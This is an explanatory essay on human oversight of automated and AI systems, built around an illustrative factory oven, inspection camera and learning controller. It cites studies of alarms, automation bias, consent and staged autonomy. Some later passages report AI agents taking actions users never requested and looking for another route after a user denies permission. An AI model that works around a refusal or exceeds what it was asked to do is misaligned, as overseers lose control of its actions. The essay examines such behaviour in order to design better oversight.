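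Clothing may matter more than either. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a US road safety institute drove three cars toward an adult-sized dummy at 25 mph in the dark. These are the average reductions in speed with the crosswalk lit to the federally recommended level:

| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
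| Black | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| White | 62% | 32% | 100% |

The strips' pattern resembled the one on road workers' outfits, which helps human drivers recognise a moving person. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for them under any lighting tested. The Subaru did far better, so the problem isn't inevitable.

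AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested how four newer cars responded to a pedestrian target in a full high-visibility outfit. During the day, the outfit did no harm and sometimes improved detection. At night, its effect varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

A factory vehicle is usually slower than these cars and works in better light. It may also use a laser scanner that stops it for any obstacle, whether or not software recognises it as a person. The road tests therefore can't be used to estimate the danger in a plant, but they do suggest that a manufacturer should test its cameras with people in their work clothes, including reflective vests.

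### Checking decisions one at a time

Having a person check each decision can work well as a remedy for bias in bracket inspection, because the operator can measure a rejected part to see whether it is good. If the operator rechecks every alarm accurately and the plant records the operator's verdicts, both suppliers will end up with 95 rejected parts and equally good records. At 20 seconds per bracket, rechecking takes about three hours for the first supplier's alarms and six hours for the second's.

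But the operator may do all this work without noticing the bias. Out of every 20 rejected parts, about 17 are good if they come from the first supplier and 18 if they come from the second. Nobody would notice that difference from handling brackets. The camera's false rejection rate is twice as high for the second supplier, but the operator sees only more rejected parts, with nearly the same share of good ones. To see the bias, someone has to divide each supplier's false rejections by the number of good parts it delivered.

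The operator also sees only the parts that the camera rejects. If the camera missed more defects from one supplier, that supplier's parts would set off fewer alarms and its record would look better. The operator could not discover this even by checking every alarm.

Decisions about people are harder to check than inspections of parts, since there is often nothing comparable to measure. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and part of their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task.

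Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they were as likely to follow its advice as others were to follow the fair AI's. Without AI, participants favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI.

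Participants often ignored the AI, and their own preferences affected their choices as much with either system as without one. Their behavior was therefore not simple automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence. The human overseers let some of the AI's bias through and added their own.

The experiment used small payments and brief descriptions of strangers. A supervisor who has worked beside someone for five years knows much more about that person, but may also have stronger prejudices. Still, the result casts doubt on plans to deal with biased worker scores by having a manager approve each one.

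Reviewers can make a reasonable algorithm's results worse. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, describes research on US judges who commonly overruled algorithmic recommendations in ways that harmed defendants. A later study found that following the recommendations would have considerably reduced imprisonment without making the public less safe. ZEW also reports an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people identify the bias. Explanations are therefore useful, but people who know about a bias may still fail to correct for it, as the warned participants did in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment.

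### Auditing error rates by group

An audit by group measures differences in error rates that a reviewer can't see when checking one case at a time. The plant could take 500 brackets from each supplier, all confirmed good by measurement, and run them past the camera. If the false rejection rates are 5% and 10%, the camera should reject about 25 of the first supplier's brackets and 50 of the second's. A gap that large would rarely happen by chance.

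Missed defects need a different test. The camera passes 9,410 of the first supplier's 10,000 parts, and only five of those are defective, so an inspector who picked passed parts at random would have to check about 1,900 to find one. It would be much quicker to set aside 100 defective brackets from each supplier and see how many the camera catches. The plant should repeat both tests when the resin, lighting or software changes.

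There is some evidence that audits comparing accuracy across groups lead to improvements. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts how the *Gender Shades* audit of commercial facial analysis found almost perfect accuracy for lighter-skinned men and error rates above 30% for darker-skinned women. After the audit was published, the companies it examined updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps. A factory's private audit puts much less pressure on a camera supplier than a public one, unless the factory can threaten to buy from someone else.

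Auditors also have to decide which error measures should be equal across suppliers, depending on the decision at hand. Suppose a third supplier really does have 5% defective parts, and the camera has the same error rates for its parts as for the first supplier's. Of 10,000 parts, it would correctly reject 475 and wrongly reject another 475. Half of the third supplier's rejected parts would be defective, compared with 16% of the first's, so a rejection is much stronger evidence of a defect in the third supplier's parts. In general, no choice of threshold can make both the error rates and the share of rejected parts that are defective equal across suppliers.

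Small groups are the hardest to audit. If only six women do a particular job, a few unusual weeks could create or hide a difference in their scores. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), on systems schools use to identify struggling students, found that fairness methods work worst for students with the least data. Under the schools' purchasing arrangements, the vendor controlled the model, which also limited what the schools could change. A plant that buys its inspection software could have the same problem, so its contract should give it the right to test the software on its own parts and adjust the threshold.

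If the audit finds a gap, the plant can retrain the software with more pictures of pale brackets, improve the lighting, or set a separate threshold for pale brackets. A separate threshold may let more defective ones through, so somebody has to decide how many extra defects are acceptable in exchange for treating the supplier fairly.

The second supplier can't easily uncover the bias alone. If it asked for its rejected parts back, it would find that 91% of them were good and could fairly complain. But the first supplier could make almost the same complaint, because 84% of its rejected parts were good. Only the plant has both suppliers' totals, so somebody there has to compare them.

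## Keeping operators informed

Mo and colleagues want people to have information first, and consent and intervention both depend on it. An operator needs the facts that matter to a decision, early enough to use them and in a form that makes sense. A plant can fail to provide this even when every sensor works. An operator who rechecks every rejected bracket may still miss the camera's bias despite having plenty of information.

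### From a sensor to a decision

Suppose the fan that circulates hot air in the imagined oven begins to wear out. (The plant's numbers are again illustrative.) The air at the back falls to 165 °C, but the only temperature sensor is near the heaters, where the air is still 180 °C. No alarm sounds, because the low-temperature alarm uses the same sensor. The heaters now run at 45% of full power instead of the usual 60%, but this appears on a screen page that the operator rarely opens.

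An operator who opens the page still has to work out what the lower power means. A new operator might take it for an energy saving, while an experienced one might realise that hot air isn't reaching the back of the oven and expect the brackets there to come out soft.

Mica Endsley calls this kind of understanding situation awareness and divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The operator who never opens the page fails at perception, and the one who sees an energy saving fails at understanding. An operator who realises that the fan is failing but assumes that the brackets already in the oven will be fine fails at projection. A bigger screen would help only with perception. Understanding might need a diagram of the airflow, and projection might need a forecast of how the load will turn out.

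The learning controller makes this fault harder to notice. When the camera rejects more brackets, the controller raises the target to 186 °C. The rejects fall again, and production looks normal until the target reaches its limit of 190 °C. By then, the fan may be close to breaking down. An operator who set the temperature by hand would at least have known that the oven needed more heat every week.

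### Alarms and alarm floods

An alarm should mean that something is abnormal and that the operator has to respond soon. If there is nothing for the operator to do, the event belongs in a log.

Rationalisation means checking every alarm against this purpose. For each alarm, engineers and operators ask what could cause it, how the operator should respond and what would happen if nobody did. They remove alarms that have no useful response, and give the others a sensible limit and a priority.

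The best-known targets for alarm rates come from ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a British guide. In the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, an average of about six alarms an hour is very likely to be acceptable for one operator, and about 12 is the most an operator can manage. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes. Floods should take up less than 1% of the time, or about five minutes in an eight-hour shift.

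The bracket plant could easily exceed these rates. In an eight-hour shift, it could run 12 cures back to back, of 60 brackets each. If the camera rejects 5.9% of the brackets, as it did for the first supplier, that is about 42 per shift.

| Alarms in one shift | Before rationalisation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cure started, cure finished, door opened, target changed (12 of each) | 48 | 0 |
| Each rejected bracket | 42 | 0 |
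| Unusually many rejects in one load | 0 | 2 |
| Oven and robot faults | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 12 |
| Average per hour | 12.5 | 1.5 |

Before rationalisation, the plant's alarm rate is just over the manageable limit, and nine in ten alarms require no response. Afterwards, the operator has good reason to pay attention when an alarm sounds.

Alarms can come in floods even when the average rate is low. Suppose the compressed air fails at 2 p.m. The gripper drops a tray, the robot stops, the pusher jams and the oven door won't close. Together these faults set off 14 alarms in three minutes. If the operator spends a minute on each alarm, the last will wait about ten minutes. The shift's average is still only 3.25 alarms an hour, which would look excellent in a monthly report.

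Engineers can program the system to show only the loss of air pressure and hide the alarms it causes. This works for causes they have thought of, but it could also hide a door alarm that had a different cause.

### Four kinds of support in a simulated plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested how much different kinds of support help during faults. They recruited 92 people to run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, and divided them into four groups of 23:

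- The baseline group had procedures on paper and alarms without priorities.
- The priority group had the same paper procedures, but with prioritised alarms.
- The screen group had prioritised alarms and read the procedures on a screen.
- The AI group had everything the screen group had, plus an AI decision aid. It detected faults early, warned of their consequences and gave a shortened list of steps suited to the situation.

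The study calls its prioritised alarms "alarm rationalization", but few alarms, if any, seem to have been removed. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, describes displays with red, orange and yellow alarms for three groups and only white alarms for the baseline group. The experiment is therefore better evidence about ranking alarms than about having fewer of them.

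Participants had 30 to 45 minutes of training and then dealt with three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. Next, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup while turning down a pump. The hardest fault could overheat the reactor and caused an alarm flood. Participants couldn't repair it from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor stable for 18 minutes while a field operator worked on the cooling.

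The simulator recorded how quickly and accurately people acted, how many alarms went off, which displays and procedures they opened, and how badly things went for the plant. Amazu and colleagues analysed data from 87 participants, comparing each group with the one that had slightly less support. These were the main significant differences:

| Support added | Tank pressure fault | Nitrogen supply fault | Reactor fault with alarm flood |
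|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm priorities | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer failures, though less accurate settings |
| Procedures on screen | Faster response | Fewer poor performances, but also fewer of the best | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI aid | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | Faster and more accurate action, milder consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

The AI aid clearly helped with the two easier faults. During the flood, when operators would presumably need help most, its only significant effect was that people acknowledged more alarms. Alarm priorities, by contrast, made little difference until the flood.

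These comparisons involved 96 statistical tests, so about five would probably have come out significant by chance even if the support had no effect. The AI group's gains in speed are much too clear to be due to chance. The benefit of priorities during the flood is less certain, with a p-value of 0.034 for failures.

Amazu and colleagues also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. For the reactor fault, success meant that the temperature never reached its highest alarm. The models agree reasonably well about the nitrogen fault but rank the groups differently in the flood:

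| Estimated chance of success | Baseline | Priority | Screen | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fault, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Nitrogen fault, logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reactor fault, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Reactor fault, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The Bayesian network is the basis for the study's conclusion that familiar paper procedures may work better than advanced tools in very complex situations. The logistic regression, however, gives the AI group the best result. It appears to treat the groups as the numbers 1 to 4 with a single coefficient, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise from one group to the next, even if the real results did not rise steadily. The Bayesian network can give each group its own value, so its ranking is probably closer to what happened.

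With just over 20 people in each group, the gap between 52% and 31% could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that paper is better than AI. Neither moving from paper to screen nor adding AI changed the failure rate significantly. The safer conclusion is that every group failed often during the flood, and that the AI aid didn't solve the problem.

In the Bayesian network, the number of alarms was the best predictor of failure. A plant that is getting out of control sets off more alarms, so the alarms didn't necessarily cause the failures. A control room could still use a rising count as a sign that the operator needs help.

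### Why the AI aid helped less in the flood

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024) includes researchers' notes that suggest some reasons. Several participants didn't notice the AI's suggestions straight away. Some tried to follow the suggestions and the on-screen procedures together, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. The aid was meant to reduce the information people had to deal with, but it gave these participants another source to compare.

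During the reactor fault, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none of them managed to focus on that alarm alone. A suggestion box in the corner of a screen probably can't hold someone's attention during an alarm flood if a supervisor's direct instruction can't.

Participants also had trouble judging whether their actions were working. The procedures sometimes listed no waiting time after a step, and people who saw no immediate effect tended to assume they had failed and try something else. This is a failure of projection in Endsley's sense. The bracket plant could easily avoid it by displaying the expected result beside each action, such as "the temperature should start to fall within four minutes".

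Smaller details of the display mattered too. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

### How far the results apply to real operators

Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, with a mean age of 25. They understood the chemistry but had practised on this plant for less than an hour. Experienced operators would already know which alarms usually matter, so coloured priorities might help them less. They might also be quicker to spot a bad suggestion from the AI, or more reluctant to accept a good one.

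Everyone faced the faults in the same order, so tiredness may have made the reactor fault look harder than it was, while practice may have made it look easier. The companion paper also acknowledges that the experiment didn't examine long-term effects.

Operators in real control rooms also have to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong, which this experiment could hardly reproduce. The fault began 60 seconds after the start of each test, and participants knew they were there to deal with problems. An operator at the bracket plant might have an uneventful month before the fan fails. The experiment tests whether people can use information once they are paying attention, but not whether they would still be paying attention after 200 hours of normal production.

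### Faster decisions with less awareness

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) looks more closely at the people with on-screen procedures and those who also had the AI. The AI group acted faster and reported a lower workload, but the plant's overall recovery was about the same in both groups. The abstract says the AI increased situation awareness, but the results section reports lower awareness in the AI group. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) also warns of lower awareness and suggests it may come from depending too much on the system's guidance.

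This is a plausible danger, but the two measures of awareness make it hard to tell how large it is. One is a questionnaire called SART, in which people rate their own understanding, the demands of the situation and the attention they gave it. The companion paper calculates the score as:

Awareness = understanding − (demand − attention)

Suppose two operators both rate their understanding at 12 and the demand at 12, but one rates attention at 18 and the other, who has the AI's help, rates it at 14. Their awareness scores are 18 and 14, although they understand the plant equally well. A tool that lets people concentrate less can therefore lower their score without reducing their understanding.

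For the other measure, SPAM, a researcher asked questions during the task about perception, understanding and projection. The companion paper lists different questions for participants who had the AI. They had to say what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear, while other participants had to say why an alarm had gone off. Someone in the AI group could therefore answer well without knowing why the pressure was falling.

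The experiment gives some reason to worry about a loss of awareness, but no reliable estimate of its size. Researchers could make a better comparison by asking everyone the same questions about the plant, then switching off the AI to see who could continue without it.

### What to know about an autonomous controller

An operator who works with an autonomous controller has to understand both the controller and the equipment it controls. *Human in the Loop* (Turner, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study of an automated system for operating NASA satellites. The system needed a lot of human intervention, but its operators couldn't inspect the lower-level tasks or see how it was making decisions.

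In the bracket plant, the operator needs to know the controller's current goal to interpret a drop to 174 °C. The drop may be deliberate if a manager has told the controller to save energy, but it might indicate a bad sensor if the controller is supposed to be reducing rejects.

The operator also needs to know how close the controller is to its limits. A target of 188 °C is well below the trip at 210 °C, but it leaves the controller only 2 °C before it can no longer compensate for a failing fan. Another limit is that the controller has no information about the fan, so the operator has to remember that the controller can't rule out a fan problem.

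A controller's confidence is harder to display honestly. The controller might report 95% confidence in a temperature because that temperature worked well for earlier batches, even though today's resin is new. It would be more useful to show how closely the current batch resembles those in the training data.

The AI aid in the formaldehyde plant sensibly limited false precision by comparing the outputs of two models. One model, built on expert knowledge, produced a range for a valve setting, and another, trained by trial and error, produced an exact value. Abbas and colleagues designed the aid to display the exact value only if it fell within the range. Otherwise the operator saw just the range and the procedure. A range without an exact value therefore meant that the models disagreed, though operators would need training to recognize this.

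Finally, the operator should know what the controller will do next and when. A message such as "Raising the target to 186 °C at the next load" gives the operator time to look at the brackets first.

Turner and colleagues argue that people must keep oversight of critical information flows, but not every adjustment is critical. If the controller sounded an alert for each one, it would soon recreate the problem that rationalisation had solved. The plant could instead show the goal, the remaining margin and the next change on one line of the main screen, and sound an alarm only if the target drifted by more than 5 °C in a week, a threshold that would have caught the worn fan.

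### When explanations help

An explanation is supposed to let the operator judge whether a particular decision is right. Mancuso and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that explainability is critical to situation awareness and good decisions, especially under pressure. But some of their evidence comes from papers on the formaldehyde experiment, which supports this claim only weakly.

Abbas and colleagues found that participants who rated the AI as easier to understand had better SPAM scores, which is almost inevitable if the SPAM questions ask whether the suggestion was clear. People who trusted the AI more also reacted faster, as did those who said the exact valve settings had increased their trust. Fast reactions are useful when the suggestion is right, but reaction time didn't help either of the 2025 study's models predict who would fail.

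The experiment also didn't compare explained suggestions with unexplained ones. The AI group received the cause of the fault, the shortened procedure and the valve settings together, so any benefit could have come from the instructions alone.

An explanation could increase trust without improving a decision. Suppose the screen shows that the learning controller raised the temperature to 186 °C because rejects had doubled over the last three loads. This is true and sounds reasonable, so the operator is more likely to accept the change, and the fan continues to wear out. If the screen also showed that nearly all the rejects came from the back of the oven, the operator would have a reason to look for another cause. The experiment on biased algorithms that ZEW describes gives some support for this kind of explanation, because a simple explanation helped more people identify the bias.

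The formaldehyde experiment can't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice, because the researchers treated the AI's suggestions as ideal and counted departures from them as errors. The bracket plant could test this on its own simulator by giving operators 20 proposed temperature changes, five of them based on a faulty sensor, and explaining the proposals to only half of the operators. If the explanations made people accept more of the good proposals but also more of the five bad ones, the plant would have raised trust without making its operators better at judging the controller.

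## Consent to a machine's decisions

An operator who accepts a proposed change to the oven's temperature consents to one machine action on the plant's behalf, as part of the system that controls the oven. The same operator may never have agreed to work beside a robot or to let a camera time every task. Here the operator is someone the system affects, and can consent only for themselves. Mo and colleagues want people to be able to consent, which could mean either kind of consent.

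A plant can let workers approve a machine's actions without seeking their consent to decisions that affect them. It could require an operator to confirm every temperature change, yet install a camera without asking anybody. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises the oversight debate for centring on the operator who uses an AI system, when the person subject to a decision also needs room to understand, question and reshape it. In a factory, the operator and the person subject to the decision are often the same, so a plant can easily mistake a confirm button for respect for workers' wishes.

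### Waiting for a yes or acting until a no

Under management by consent, a machine acts only after a person agrees (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), whereas under management by exception it acts unless a person objects (level 6). If the operator is busy elsewhere, a machine managed by consent keeps its old setting.

Keeping the old setting until an operator approves a change is often safer, but not when the old setting is causing the defect. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the camera detects scorched brackets after a cure at 188 °C, and the learning controller proposes 180 °C for the next load. If the operator is clearing a jam and doesn't approve the change in time, management by consent will leave the setting at 188 °C and the next load will scorch too. The plant could let the controller lower the temperature without approval but require approval to raise it, though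 someone would then have to check the cooler loads for soft brackets.

Airline pilots have experience of both management by consent and management by exception. *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* reports a survey of 206 pilots, who strongly preferred consent, mainly because it gave them control. They leaned towards exception when they were short of time, had a high workload or were doing a less critical task.

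Letting a machine act unless the pilot vetoes it is reasonable for minor tasks but risky for the rest, because a busy pilot is less likely to notice when a veto is needed. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) cites psychological research showing that people are relatively poor monitors, and simulator studies in which they often failed to detect problems in tasks they had delegated.

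### Pilots who agreed to the wrong thing

A different weakness of management by consent is that people can approve an action without understanding it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents, each containing a different conflict, while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so didn't stop the automation's proposed actions.

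Some of the conflicts were in the goal itself, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one (Olson and Sarter, 1999, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*). Other conflicts arose when the automation carried out an instruction in a way the pilot didn't expect. The pilots were particularly bad at detecting these, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

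An operator at the oven could also approve a change without knowing it. The operator would probably refuse to cure brackets at 150 °C, because the number is obviously wrong. But suppose the screen shows a proposed temperature of 186 °C, and the controller also lengthens the cure from 40 to 45 minutes because its model treats temperature and time as one setting. An operator who accepts the sensible temperature also approves the longer cure, which the screen didn't display. Listing every pending change on the screen would help more than asking the operator to confirm a second time.

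Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, adds that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both made detection worse. The first result makes sense because a pilot who trusts an instruction has less reason to check it. The second is more surprising, and suggests that distrusting the automation doesn't necessarily make an operator more careful.

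Misunderstandings of this kind can kill people. Olson describes an Airbus A320 crew who tried to enter a descent angle of 3.0 degrees while approaching Strasbourg in 1992. The autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

All this evidence comes from aviation. An oven operator often has longer to decide than a pilot in a descent, but probably has much less training and no simulator to practise in. Olson thinks the same issues arise in highly automated systems generally. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show how often a factory operator would miss a conflict.

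### Thirty proposals an hour

Suppose the bracket plant adds more ovens, and the operator now receives 30 proposals an hour. Checking one properly takes four minutes, because the operator has to read the second thermometer, look at the last tray and compare the proposal with the recipe. An hour's proposals therefore take two hours to check. After 40 minutes, 20 proposals have arrived and the operator has checked ten. The next proposal will wait 40 minutes to be checked, as long as a whole cure.

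In practice, the operator would probably check less carefully or stop checking. Some software users have done the latter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and the files they work on, and counted user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions had automatic approval, which some users had switched on because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompts didn't tell users enough about what they were approving. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

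The plant could reduce the checking workload by agreeing on temperature limits in advance. The controller might be free to set any target between 175 and 185 °C, but need approval for any other target between 170 and 190 °C. The PLC would reject targets outside the wider range. If this left three proposals an hour, checking them would take 12 minutes of each hour. The operator, or more likely the process engineer, would consent to a set of limits instead of to each action.

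Some software agents work in a similar way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let an agent act freely inside a closed-off environment and interrupt the user only when an operation crosses its boundary. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do, so that the system always blocks some, always allows others and sends the rest to a person. Curing a bracket is irreversible, so the plant's inner band should depend mostly on how much a spoiled load costs.

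However, asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily produce better answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, while another first set four categories of action, such as spending money, to "allow", "ask" or "never".

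| Result | Asked about every action | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions that went ahead | 40% | 60% |

The people with rules received fewer prompts but let more unrequested actions through. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions, and they usually said yes when asked. It's unclear why they approved more, but setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Participants in both groups reported a high level of control, so a plant shouldn't rely on operators' own sense of being in charge.

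Some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved. Excluding that call, the approval rates are still 32% and 61%. The bigger limitations are that participants did imaginary errands for about 11 minutes, and that Yan recruited some of the second group later, without random assignment. For the bracket plant, the experiment suggests that an envelope has to settle most cases firmly in advance, and that the operator may not give more care to the three proposals an hour that remain.

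### Automation bias and routine approval

Automation bias (accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence) depends partly on how much effort it takes to correct the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if a correction took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. If the bracket plant lets operators approve a proposal with one tap but makes them type a reason for refusing, it encourages them to approve.

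Habit seems to matter too. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people relied too much on an AI's recommendations, and more so with repeated use. It also reports that pilots said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but rejected having to check every recommendation. This is understandable, since a system that needs a complete check every time doesn't save much work, but it leaves open which recommendations they would check.

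Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), many of the studies that found this bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it, or none.

The best industrial evidence comes from an experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Forty-eight experienced workers had 35 minutes to inspect 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defective boards. All the workers saw an AI's quality score for each board, and those assigned to one group also saw a heatmap showing where the AI suspected a defect.

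The workers with only the score overruled 86.4% of the AI's wrong predictions, which is a long way from blind acceptance. Those with heatmaps overruled 96.9%. But the first group also overruled 6.5% of the correct predictions, compared with 1.4% in the second. There were far more correct predictions than wrong ones, so this mattered more. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of mistakes per worker:

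| Mistakes in 200 pictures | AI alone | Worker with score | Worker with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, and its answer stands | 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| AI right, but the worker overrules it | 0 | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Total | 5 | 13.4 | 2.9 |

Human approval made the results much worse when workers saw only the AI's score, and better when they could see what the score was based on. Workers rejecting good advice was a larger problem than automation bias, and managers who worried only about automation bias would have missed it.

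At Siemens, explanations also helped people reject bad advice, which the formaldehyde experiment couldn't test. But when Senoner and colleagues repeated the exercise with 113 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the heatmap group overruled slightly fewer of the AI's wrong predictions (51%, compared with 58%). *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports a simulation of inspection in a chocolate factory. Highlighting the suspected fault made people faster, but its effect on their errors depended heavily on how accurate the AI was. A heatmap probably helps most when the worker can see at a glance that the highlighted spot is fine.

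The Siemens workers also knew they were in an experiment, and one picture in seven showed a defect. An inspector who sees one defect in 100 parts, day after day, may well become less careful. Two of the original 56 workers approved every board, and the researchers excluded them for obvious misbehaviour. That was fair for the experiment, but in a plant those two people would still be approving boards.

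### From recommending to acting

A plant doesn't have to choose between approving everything and approving nothing. It can give a machine authority in stages, as Yokogawa and JSR did when they tested their AI on a simulation, past records and live data before it controlled any valves. For the oven's learning controller, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the controller may do | What the operator does |
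|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Calculate a temperature that the oven doesn't use | Sets the temperature and later compares the two |
| Recommendation | Suggest a temperature on the screen | Decides, then enters the temperature by hand |
| Action with approval | Change the temperature after a yes | Checks each proposal |
| Action within narrow limits | Choose from 175 to 185 °C, and ask about the rest | Checks about three proposals an hour and a sample of the other changes |
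| Action within full limits | Choose from 170 to 190 °C | Watches for trends and can move the controller back a stage |

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar ladder for AI agents that help run computer networks. Each rung specifies what the agent may read, what it may change and which checks it can't bypass. An agent may be allowed to draft a change but not to carry it out. The paper's review of the research found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change settings or run a system by themselves. This is worrying because mistakes do the most damage on the upper rungs, and it would probably be worse in a factory, where mistakes are harder to undo.

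People can also trust the checks between stages too much. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents. Besides monitoring the agents and reviewing their work, the developers set limits beforehand and planned tasks with the agents. But they wanted oversight to be efficient rather than perfect, and some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A process engineer could similarly assume that a system that passed a silent trial in January is certain to work in July.

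A refusal also has to apply beyond the specific request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software agents look for another route when a user denies them permission. One user refused several requests, saw the agent carry on with a different approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If the operator refuses 188 °C because the brackets are scorching, the controller shouldn't be able to get the same result with a longer cure, so the envelope needs to cover the combination of time and temperature.

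### What 300 approvals in a row can show

Managers need some rule for deciding when the controller can move up a stage. Suppose operators have approved 300 proposals in a row and found nothing wrong with any of them. If 1% of the controller's proposals were bad, the chance of 300 good ones in a row would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

This is just under 5%, so the managers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than about 1%. At 30 proposals an hour, an error rate of 1% could still mean a bad proposal about every three hours, which might be acceptable for small adjustments.

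The calculation only works if the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 proposals came from ten batches of resin, with 30 nearly identical proposals for each. If the controller is right about a batch, it will probably be right all 30 times, so the plant has closer to ten independent cases. Ten cases without an error only show, with the same confidence, that the controller goes wrong on no more than about 26% of batches (0.74^10 ≈ 0.049).

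Conditions also have to stay the same, so the count should start again when the resin changes or engineers retrain the controller. The plant should then move the controller back a stage, but managers may resist this if they have already given the operator other work.

An approval counts as evidence only if the operator would have noticed a bad proposal. If operators catch half of the bad ones, 300 clean approvals put the upper limit on the rate of bad proposals at about 2% instead of 1%. If they approve everything, the approvals provide no evidence about the controller. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The managers would learn more by measuring the brackets from those 300 cures. They could also mix a few deliberately bad proposals in with the real ones, with the PLC set to block them, and count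 how many the operators refuse.

### When the worker is the one affected

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the assurance case, the structured argument engineers use to show that a system is acceptably safe, to whether using the system is ethically acceptable. One goal is informed consent, meaning that people whose autonomy is at risk should have the information and the opportunity to agree to the system's use or opt out. These people include directly affected workers, although the paper's worked example is a robo-taxi service.

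Suppose the bracket plant wants to use a camera to time manual tasks. To consent, workers would need to know what it records, who sees the results, and whether the results affect pay or shifts. They would also need a real way to opt out, such as equivalent work away from the camera. With one operator per shift, the plant may have no such work to offer.

Employees may not be able to refuse freely. Someone who needs the wages may sign a consent form because they expect to lose shifts otherwise, even if nobody has threatened them. If a worker who refused would be dismissed or quietly moved to nights, a signature is poor evidence of agreement. Employers may also be unable to exempt individuals who refuse, because a camera that films a shared workbench can't easily leave out the three people in 20 who object.

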